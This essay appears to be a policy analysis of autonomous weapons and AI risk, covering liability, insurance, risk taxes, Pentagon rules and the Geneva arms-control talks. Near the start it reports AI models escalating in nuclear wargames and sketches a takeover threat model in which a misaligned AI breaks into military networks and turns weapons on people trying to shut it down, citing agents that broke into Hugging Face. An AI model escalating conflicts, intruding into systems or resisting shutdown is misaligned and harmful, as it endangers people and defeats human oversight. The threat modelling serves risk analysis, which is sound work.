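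In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between AI models show how the models behave, but not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think the models escalate partly because of their training data. Classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and few writers explain how to accept defeat.

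These experiments concern AI advisers, not the software that steers a drone. The main danger with advisers, as with early-warning systems, is that they fail, and safety spending could reduce that danger. Developers could test their models under deadlines and in several languages, and contractors could make false alarms less likely. Governments would also have to train officers to question the systems' output, which suppliers cannot do for them.

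### Weapons that a misaligned AI could seize

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If it became capable enough, it might take control of armed machines and use them against people who tried to shut it down. To cause an existential catastrophe this way, it would have to break into military networks, find enough weapons there, and keep them supplied with fuel and ammunition while humans fought back.

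The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes the first of these steps easier to believe. But the agents were not looking for weapons, and a well-defended military network should be harder to enter. An AI that could do all this might also have other ways to cause a catastrophe, such as designing a pathogen, so drones may add less to the total risk than they seem to.

Autonomous weapons would add most to the risk of an existential catastrophe if they replaced soldiers on a large scale. An AI that took over a military headquarters today would still need thousands of people to carry out its orders, and many would refuse or ask questions. An army of autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle, especially if one program coordinated all of them.

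This is a danger from failure, and security work by the manufacturer would help. A company could make its weapons reject unauthorised software updates, or give each machine a physical switch that no program can override. It would have some reason to do so because its customer also fears enemy hackers. It has less incentive to test the weapon's own AI for hidden goals, since a buyer can't easily tell whether such tests have worked.

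The same army could serve a human ruler. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that replacing soldiers with machines threatens representative government unless strong safeguards prevent the machines' misuse. A dictatorship that faced no risk of mutiny could last a very long time, and it would count as an existential catastrophe if it spread across the world. Better protection against hackers would make such a ruler's army more dependable.

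## Remedies that make firms pay for risk

A company gains little by fitting its drones with a lock or testing them for hidden goals if it never pays for the harm they cause. Governments can change what the company pays. Liability raises *L*, the amount it expects to pay after an accident, while a tax on risk charges it before any accident happens. A subsidy covers part of what the company spends on safety, and a promise to give away profits reduces what it gains by beating its rivals.

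Most of these proposals concern AI developers or nuclear plants. Weapons are a harder case because the customer is a state, which can also change the law.

### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which are uncommon and create large risks no matter how careful people are. He wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of advanced AI the same way.

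Victims of an AI accident generally have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his own research, that not building the system doesn't count as such a precaution. A developer could therefore follow every known safety practice, release a system that nobody knows how to control, and owe nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would have a reason to wait for better safety tools. It would also have to decide which precautions are worth taking, and it probably knows more about that than a regulator does. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that lawsuits are more than the stopgap until regulation that some scholars consider them, because liability deals directly with the externality.

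Strict liability works only if the company can pay. Gabriel Weil said in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that insurance policies top out at around $10bn. At $10m per life, that covers 1,000 deaths. An accident that killed a million people would create damages of $10tn, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Punitive damages for near-misses

Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals that a company risked a catastrophe, the company should pay for that risk too. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50m accident and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a million people. The expected harm is $0.5m from the first risk and, at $10m per life, $1m from the second. If courts award only compensation, the company has a financial reason to consider only the $0.5m. Weil would add $100m in punitive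 damages when the smaller accident happens, because a 1 percent chance of paying $100m has an expected cost of $1m. A precaution that costs $0.6m and halves both risks would then save the company $0.75m instead of $0.25m, making it worth buying.

The company might also spend only on preventing the smaller accident, which would save it the punitive damages but leave the catastrophe just as likely. Weil would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller accident would also have reduced the risk of the catastrophe.

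The method can handle only very small risks of extinction. In the interview, Weil gave the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, which together come to 8,100 expected deaths, or $81bn. If the chance of a near-miss were 1 percent, the punitive award would have to be $8.1tn. A company that can pay at most $10bn would expect to lose no more than $100m from a 1 percent chance of a near-miss, which matches the expected harm from a 1 in 800 million chance of extinction. Weil assumed a ceiling of $1tn in his paper, which raises the extinction risk covered to 1 in 8 million. More frequent near-misses would raise it further, but he conceded in a discussion of his summary that the scheme wouldn't work very well if developers expect near-misses to be rare.

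Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objected that the awards might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, that courts would struggle to estimate how an accident relates to a catastrophe, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil told AXRP that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't lean in one direction, but this holds only if the company can pay. Once the correct award exceeds the company's assets, an overestimate costs it nothing extra, while a large enough underestimate still saves it money. US law also limits punitive damages to malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change that.

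### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear cap

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which advertised a talk he gave in February. The best-known precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs payments to the public after an accident at an American nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for July 2025:

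| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500m |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, $158m per reactor | $15bn |
| Surcharge | The same owners, another 5 percent | $0.75bn |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The industry's liability therefore stops at about $16.3bn for an accident at one reactor. The insurers paid about $71m after Three Mile Island, but the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) cites reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90bn of damage to the public. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8bn. Critics call the cap a subsidy. Supporters reply that it guarantees victims prompt payment, and owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

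The Act does more to compensate victims than to make owners invest in safety. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same $158m into the second layer as the owner of any other, about 1 percent of the total. That gives owners a reason to watch each other, as they do through their institute in Atlanta, but only a weak reason to spend more on their own plants. Insurance premiums don't add much pressure either. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells the first layer, employs engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is $1.1m a year, so a 20 percent discount would save the owner only $220,000 a year.

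*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI catastrophes, in which private insurers and the industry pay first and the government covers the rest. In return, the government could demand security measures or contributions from developers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that the parties could dispute what counts as an "AI incident". This is less of a problem for nuclear insurers because instruments can detect a release of radiation.

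### Events without precedent

Critics also doubt that insurers can price an event that has never happened. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reviews insurers' record in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He finds that they have done fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure, such as nuclear accidents. They suffered ruinous losses from dangers they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. Insurers often refuse to cover a new catastrophic risk until a government intervenes.

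Trout would require a few leading AI developers to hold at least $2bn of insurance against named catastrophes. They couldn't buy it from their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to be stricter than their parent companies. He expected, based on conversations with insurers, that the market would fail for policies much above $500m and that smaller policies would cost 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured. He would therefore press developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, or else force existing insurers to share the risk.

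Even a crude premium, based only on the scale of a developer's operations, might lead the developer to release fewer dangerous models, although being careful wouldn't lower the premium. No premium of this kind would reflect the risk of extinction, though. An insurer with a $2bn policy loses no more from human extinction than from an accident that kills 200 people, so it would focus on preventing the smaller, likelier accident.

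### Bonds, taxes and subsidies

A company that posts a bond hands over money before it sells a product and forfeits the money if the product does a specified kind of harm. The company can't avoid the penalty by going bankrupt, and its managers notice the cost immediately. If capital costs the company 10 percent a year and the deposit earns 4 percent, a $100m bond costs $6m a year. In Texas, compulsory bonds sharply reduced the number of abandoned oil wells, but the cost of plugging a well is known and modest. Few companies could post $10bn, and a bond, like a lawsuit, is of little use if nobody survives to make a claim.

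Under a tax on risk, a company pays for the expected harm whether or not an accident follows. Trout proposed that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, and that the government cover uninsurable damage in return. The fee would depend on computing power and on a regular survey of experts. He wanted the fee to reflect the danger because the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants depended only on a plant's maximum output, so an owner couldn't lower them by running the plant more carefully. To encourage honest answers to the survey, the government would pay respondents more when their answer was more common than the others had predicted. It could also exclude a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

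Unlike damages, a tax can cover the risk of extinction, because the government collects it before any disaster. But the right amount is hard to set. At $10m per life, the fee for a 1 in a million chance of extinction would be $80bn, and nobody could tell if it should have been $8bn. Trout's survey can show what experts believe, but they may be wrong. Weil prefers liability for this reason. He told AXRP that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

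Weil is probably right about ordinary accidents, since a court can wait to see what happened. No court could do that after an extinction, so a rough fee is better than none. Even a fee set at a tenth of the right amount would encourage caution, provided the fee fell when the developer made its system safer.

A government can set a safety subsidy without estimating the probability of disaster. In the accident model, a firm that expects to pay *L* after doing harm *H* takes the right amount of care if the government pays a share 1 − *L*/*H* of its safety bill. The firm in the earlier example, which expected to pay $500m after a $10bn accident, would need a subsidy of 95 percent. Its safety spending would then rise from $18m to $61m, of which taxpayers would pay $58m. But a subsidy makes the dangerous product cheaper to develop, so there may be more of it, and it tempts companies to relabel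 ordinary engineering as safety work.

Subsidies make the most sense for research that every competitor can use. Trout would spend the revenue from his fee on such research, using a formula that rewards projects with many backers. The government would add $12m to a project if four developers each gave it $1m, but nothing if a single developer gave it $4m.

### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any extreme profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether it would also make a race safer. They added the clause to Armstrong's model, in which teams cut safety to win the prize. If the winner has to give most of the prize away, a team has less to lose by being beaten, so it has less reason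 to cut safety.

In the main example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 know each other's skill, and the risk of disaster without a clause is 23 percent. If both pledge to donate their entire windfall, neither gains by cutting safety and the risk falls to zero. Both are better off as long as they consider the donation no more than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five companies and an enmity of 1, the same formula gives a limit of 93 percent instead of 40.

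Bova and colleagues also found that companies usually prefer having the clause to having none, even after they learn who is ahead, and concluded that the promise is credible. But that comparison applies while the race is still on. A company that has won safely would gain by keeping the money, and Bova and colleagues acknowledged that such a company might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They also assumed that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would leave the race unchanged.

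### What liability does to innovation

Some evidence suggests that liability can encourage innovation, although opponents of strict liability fear it would stop companies from developing useful products. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) reviewed the evidence, including their own studies of medicine. When US states limited the non-economic damages that patients could win from doctors, patents for medical devices fell by 15 percent on average, though the highest-quality patents didn't decline. Doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits probably bought fewer devices that would help them avoid mistakes.

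Medical implants suggest that liability can also discourage innovation. In 1990 lawsuits bankrupted Vitek, which made jaw implants, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost over $40m, compared with the few thousand dollars it had earned from the implants. Many other suppliers left the market, and over the next five years new implant patents fell substantially relative to those for other devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing, making, testing or distributing an implant.

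A firm whose cameras or chips end up in a few hundred drones would have as much reason to withdraw as those suppliers had. A liability law for weapons should therefore make the company that controls the design liable, much as the Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners assume all liability to the public.

For dangerous technologies in general, strict liability with compulsory insurance still works, despite the objections, for accidents that cost up to a few billion dollars. Punitive damages can raise that limit somewhat where near-misses are common. Only payments made in advance can work against the risk of extinction, which leaves the tax and the subsidy as remedies.

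### Who could sue over a weapon

Strict liability for weapon makers would achieve little as long as contractors and governments keep their present immunity. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed holding the state that uses the weapon liable. A state would commit a "war tort" by seriously violating the laws of war, and would owe the victims compensation even if no individual had committed a crime. A more limited version would hold states strictly liable for lethal, fully autonomous weapons, and make manufacturers of semi-autonomous or non-lethal weapons liable only for negligence. The first two rows below describe that proposal, and the others claims that existing law allows in principle.

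| Who could sue | Whom | In which court | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian injured by a lethal, fully autonomous weapon | The state that used it | A new tribunal, or that state's own courts if it gives up its immunity | Death or injury, without proof of carelessness |
| A person injured by a semi-autonomous or non-lethal weapon | The manufacturer | A national court | Careless design or manufacture |
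| A civilian injured during a test in the United States | The US government | A US federal court | Carelessness |
| The victim's own government | The state that used the weapon | The International Court of Justice, if both states accept its jurisdiction | A breach of international law |

If states accepted the scheme, it would put pressure on their suppliers without any lawsuits against manufacturers. The drone with a 1 percent chance of destroying a $1m building across the border would be worth $10,000 less to an army that had to compensate the owner, so the manufacturer would gain by spending $5,000 to fix the fault.

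The different rules for full and partial autonomy would create a loophole. A state could avoid strict liability by having a soldier approve each target with a quick tap on a screen. The drafters would also have to decide whether states pay for civilian deaths in lawful attacks. If not, families would again have to prove a malfunction. The largest obstacle is that states have to consent, and those that expect to use autonomous weapons the most have the least reason to consent.

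### Payments through the contract

A defence ministry can cancel most of these incentives by promising to cover its supplier's losses. If it agrees to pay any damages, *L* returns to zero. It can also let the company add insurance premiums to its price. The incentive survives if careful bidders pay lower premiums and can undercut the rest, but under a contract that repays all costs, a careful company gains nothing. A tax on risk has a similar problem, because the government that collects it is also the customer. The tax would still affect a ministry with a fixed budget, which could then buy fewer drones.

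The US Energy Department has a partial solution for the contractors that run its nuclear facilities. It covers their entire liability for an accident, up to $16.6bn, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the department can also fine them for safety violations. Their directors and employees can face criminal penalties if they knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules. The government can therefore pay victims and still fine a careless contractor.

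A defence ministry could put similar fines in its contracts. Under the government contractor defense, a company has no reason to run the $2m of trials. With a $10m fine and a 30 percent chance that an inspector would notice, skipping them would cost the company $3m on average, more than the trials themselves, so it would run them. The ministry would have to stop the company from adding the fine to its price.

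The ministry could also hold back a tenth of the price for five years, as a form of bond, and pay it only if an independent body found no serious faults. This would work even if the supplier later went bankrupt, though it would be hard on start-ups that need the cash. If the company expects to pay nothing for harm to foreign civilians, the formula gives a subsidy of 100 percent, so the ministry should order the extra trials and pay for them.

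Private insurance is less promising because insurers usually exclude war and would struggle to inspect classified software. A windfall clause would have almost no effect, because ordinary arms contracts don't produce extreme profits. The ministry could reduce the pressure to rush by dividing its orders between bidders. In the earlier example, two companies competed for a $50m profit, and the delay from extra trials cost a company $1m. If the winner got $30m and the loser $20m, the same delay would cost only $0.2m.

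All these contract terms depend on what the ministry wants to prevent, which may not include harm to civilians across the border. If the ministry knowingly accepted a small risk of accidental war in return for faster defences, fining the manufacturer for that risk would make no sense, because the manufacturer delivered what was ordered.

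## Remedies that set common limits

Governments can also require or forbid particular conduct without putting a price on the harm. If every drone maker has to run the same trials, none can gain an advantage by skipping them. In Gan's model of competing AI labs, a common rule reduces the danger far more than one lab's restraint does. In practice, a limit works better when it binds more competitors and is harder to escape.

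### Pledges and investor exclusions

When a company promises not to build autonomous weapons, its rivals can make the sales it gives up. The companies most willing to promise are therefore often those with the least to lose, such as robot makers with plenty of civilian customers. A pledge could avoid this problem by taking effect only once every competitor had signed, like the windfall clause. But start-ups keep entering the arms market, so there would usually be a competitor that hadn't signed.

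Investors can make a similar promise by refusing to own shares in certain companies. Norway's 2021 ethical guidelines for its sovereign wealth fund ruled out makers of chemical weapons, cluster bombs, antipersonnel mines and blinding lasers, among others. The list didn't include autonomous weapons. Treaties already addressed everything on it, which suggests that investors tend to follow governments on this question.

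Investors who exclude a company cost it little if others will replace the money. Suppose a start-up needs $100m and half of all investors refuse to invest. If the other half ask for a yearly return of 21 percent instead of 20, the refusal costs the start-up $1m a year, roughly the pay of three test engineers.

When investors exclude every maker of autonomous weapons, they give none of them a reason to be careful, because the most careful company loses the same investors as the most careless. Investors could instead exclude only companies that skip independent trials, which would let the others raise money more cheaply. But they would need test results that companies and armies usually keep secret.

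### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to four layers of safety controls and audits, according to Gan. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

Audits could still do some good. An auditor may find a fault that the company missed, and customers may prefer a company with a clean report. But a company that receives a bad report can keep operating as before and lose only the customers who care about the result.

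The AI Futures Project, whose worked example supplied several of the numbers in Gan's model, imagined a stricter system in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running and the government sets a maximum. The forecasters judged that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent, though both figures are guesses about an imaginary scenario. The accord has auditors but no maximum, so a company that speeds up still gains as much as it did before.

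A mild speed limit wouldn't change much either. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the 18-month takeoff period by only about four months. Total computing power keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage.

The accord has even less effect on autonomous weapons. Anduril, Shield AI and the other drone makers didn't sign it, so at most it could improve the safety of the AI models they buy from companies that did.

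### What the Pentagon requires

A purchasing rule is harder to escape, because a company that ignores it can't make the sale. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Designers have to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They must check the software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it has to stop or request instructions. After any later change, developers have to show that the weapon's safety features still work. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

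Because the directive binds every bidder for a contract, it is the closest thing in the arms market to Gan's common rule, but it has gaps. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Drones like the Bumblebee, whose operator picks the target, don't need that review, and neither do supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The directive also covers only the American military, so a company can sell the same drone to another country without meeting its requirements.

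Officials sometimes neglect weaker guidelines. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on how well project teams were following them. It surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't in line with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

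Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not a formal instruction. The directive is a formal instruction.

The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said it "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he mentioned space-based interceptors that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and lessons from the war with Iran. He wanted the policy to allow for different levels of risk and to change more often.

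Different rules for different risks would be sensible, since an interceptor in space endangers fewer bystanders than a drone over a city. But the pressure to revise the policy comes mainly from people who want more weapons sooner. The Pentagon asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225m to $55bn in one year. In his June order on speeding up the military's use of AI, President Trump blamed earlier presidents for making it too hard for troops to get the newest technology, according to The Spokesman-Review.

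### The defence bill

Congress could protect the rule by making it law, since the Pentagon can't repeal a law by itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would do this in the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions, which keep the directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add practical requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

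Those records could matter most for civilians, because investigators could use them to learn what a drone hit after its operator lost contact, provided the records survived the attack. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help officials notice dangers too rare to show up in any one company's tests.

The text would also forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous systems. The testing office would have to make sure that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon has proposed this year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

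The bill may not pass. In July, a Senate motion to start debating it failed by 50 votes to 46, and eight days later the House narrowly passed its own version. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and both bills expire if Congress hasn't finished by 3 January 2027. The incident database may be the part most likely to become law, because the House bill contains a similar reporting programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

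If the bills expire, Congress will start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the autonomous weapons provisions, is in line to chair the Senate committee. The provisions are therefore likely to return, though the president could veto them.

The Pentagon wants to bring its drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to start operating. The Senate bill would create a similar command, but support for including it in the final bill looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress doesn't act, the defence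 secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

A single command could hold every drone maker to the same testing standard. But its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, so its officers may not want to wait for long trials.

### The Geneva conference

A purchasing rule can stop companies from undercutting each other on safety, but it does nothing about the race between armies. States would need an agreement to limit that race. They have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November.

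RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which draws on the Guardian's reporting, describes these positions:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Wanted a treaty within one year | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Supported a new binding protocol or were willing to | Ukraine, China, Iran and many others |
| Preferred a non-binding agreement | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey |
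| Would not commit to a binding treaty | United States |
| Led the resistance | Russia |

More than 100 states wanted new law on autonomous weapons. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reported a slightly lower count halfway through the week. China's support may be more limited than it seems. In a 2022 paper to the convention's experts, it defined unacceptable weapons as lethal machines that nobody can stop once they start, a definition few real weapons would meet.

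The convention works by consensus. The chair asks whether anyone objects to a text and adopts it only if nobody does, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision. RBC-Ukraine notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in thirty years, although its members agreed in 2003 on how to deal with unexploded munitions after a war.

A new protocol would have bound only the states that joined it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Russia may have objected anyway because a treaty can damage a weapon's reputation and shrink its export market, even among states that never sign.

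Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, details how the wording of the drafts changed through the week, though his newsletter favours a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon this became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained a call for states to "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they were gone by half past three.

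The final text asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the drafts, but diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise and the Russians had deliberately wasted time.

The government experts have two years to write the instrument and will also recommend what legal force it should have. States haven't decided whether it will be binding, whether it will ban any weapons, or how well a weapon has to work before an army may use it. The group decides by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text again in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, according to A News.

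The other route is to negotiate outside the convention. In October, 163 states voted for a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions did so in 2008 through a separate process, without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty made this way can be stronger, but, like a company pledge, it binds only those that join it.

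### Two earlier bans

In 1995, members of the same convention adopted by consensus a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently and forbids their transfer. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined it, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since.

States banned blinding lasers before armies had come to depend on them. Armies lost little, because lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people remained legal. Manufacturers could therefore give up one product and keep selling similar ones. In the month that states agreed on the ban, the US Army cancelled a laser system that might have damaged soldiers' eyes. Norinco, a Chinese state company that had advertised a blinding laser at arms fairs earlier that year, reportedly stopped producing it by about 2000.

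Antipersonnel mines were already in wide use when states banned them in 1997. The convention's members had failed to agree on a full ban, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate one elsewhere. They signed the treaty 14 months later, which supports Bonnie Docherty's claim that states could agree on a treaty in 15 months. Docherty, of Human Rights Watch, made the claim in Geneva, where she rejected an American proposal to spend five years settling the mandate. The mine treaty has no standing team of inspectors, but violations are hard to hide because mines are easy to recognise and injure people for years after a war. Its members must also report on their stocks and destroy them by a deadline.

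Before the treaty, Human Rights Watch asked 47 American companies that had made mines or their parts to give up the business. Seventeen agreed, including the electronics company Motorola, while larger arms companies such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon refused. The treaty achieved more by removing customers for mines. By 2024, about 40 of the more than 50 countries that had once produced antipersonnel mines had stopped. A manufacturer in one of those countries did not have to fear losing orders to a domestic competitor.

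Even a state that stays outside a ban can end up with fewer manufacturers of the banned weapon. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting approval for foreign sales.

The mine ban has weakened because some of its members feel threatened by Russia, which is not a party to it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. The United States, which never joined, gave antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

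Autonomous weapons have more in common with mines than with blinding lasers. Armies already use some, and radio jamming gives armies a strong reason to want more, so a ban on autonomy in general would probably fail. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes something closer to the laser protocol. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Manufacturers could then keep selling interceptors and, within limits, drones that attack vehicles.

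### The case against binding rules

Opponents of a treaty argue that it could lead to more civilian deaths by discouraging the use of autonomous weapons, if those weapons make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. The Spokesman-Review reports that at this year's UN talks, an American official called human judgement in war "often flawed" and warned against a standard that "stigmatizes innovation". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that people remain responsible even when a machine picks the target, because a commander has already decided to use force.

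The first argument depends on how many attacks an army makes. Suppose soldiers guiding drones by hand hit the wrong building in 10 of 100 attacks, and autonomous drones do so in 4 of 100. If the army still makes 100 attacks, autonomous drones prevent six mistakes. If they are cheap enough for the army to make 300 attacks, mistakes rise from 10 to 12. The argument also applies less to testing rules than to bans. Requiring weapons to pass realistic trials would stigmatise only those that fail, although it would also delay the good ones.

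The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so some states consider a new treaty unnecessary. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon they use, and many states must review whether a new weapon is lawful. But these laws don't set a minimum reliability for a drone's software. Each army sets its own standard and can lower it when a rival gets ahead.

The fear that rivals will cheat is the hardest objection to answer. In the earlier example of a nuclear arms race, a state gains 1 by building the weapon in secret but loses 1 if its rival notices and builds one too, so a state expects to gain from cheating whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50 percent. If that chance is only 10 percent, the expected gain is 0.8, and deterring the state would require a further penalty of more than 8 for getting caught.

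With autonomous weapons, the chance of detection could easily be that low. Software may be the only difference between a drone that waits for a soldier to approve each target and one that doesn't. An inspector who read the code in peacetime couldn't be sure that the drone would run the same code in a war. Few states would let an inspector read the code anyway, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises its targets could fool it.

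Investigators could learn something from attack records like those in the Senate text, but the attacking army would control those records. States could instead limit things that are easier to see, such as small drones built to kill people or launchers that release hundreds of drones at once. These limits would address the swarms that most worry the Future of Life Institute, but not the problem of two navies' software reacting to each other.

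These problems weaken a treaty between hostile armies much more than a rule for companies. A defence ministry can make its suppliers hand over their code and rerun trials whenever the software changes. If several allied ministries adopted the same tests, a company would find it harder to avoid them by selling a less tested drone to one of the allies. These rules would not bind the Russian or Chinese armies, so in a crisis each ministry would still be tempted to cut the trials short.
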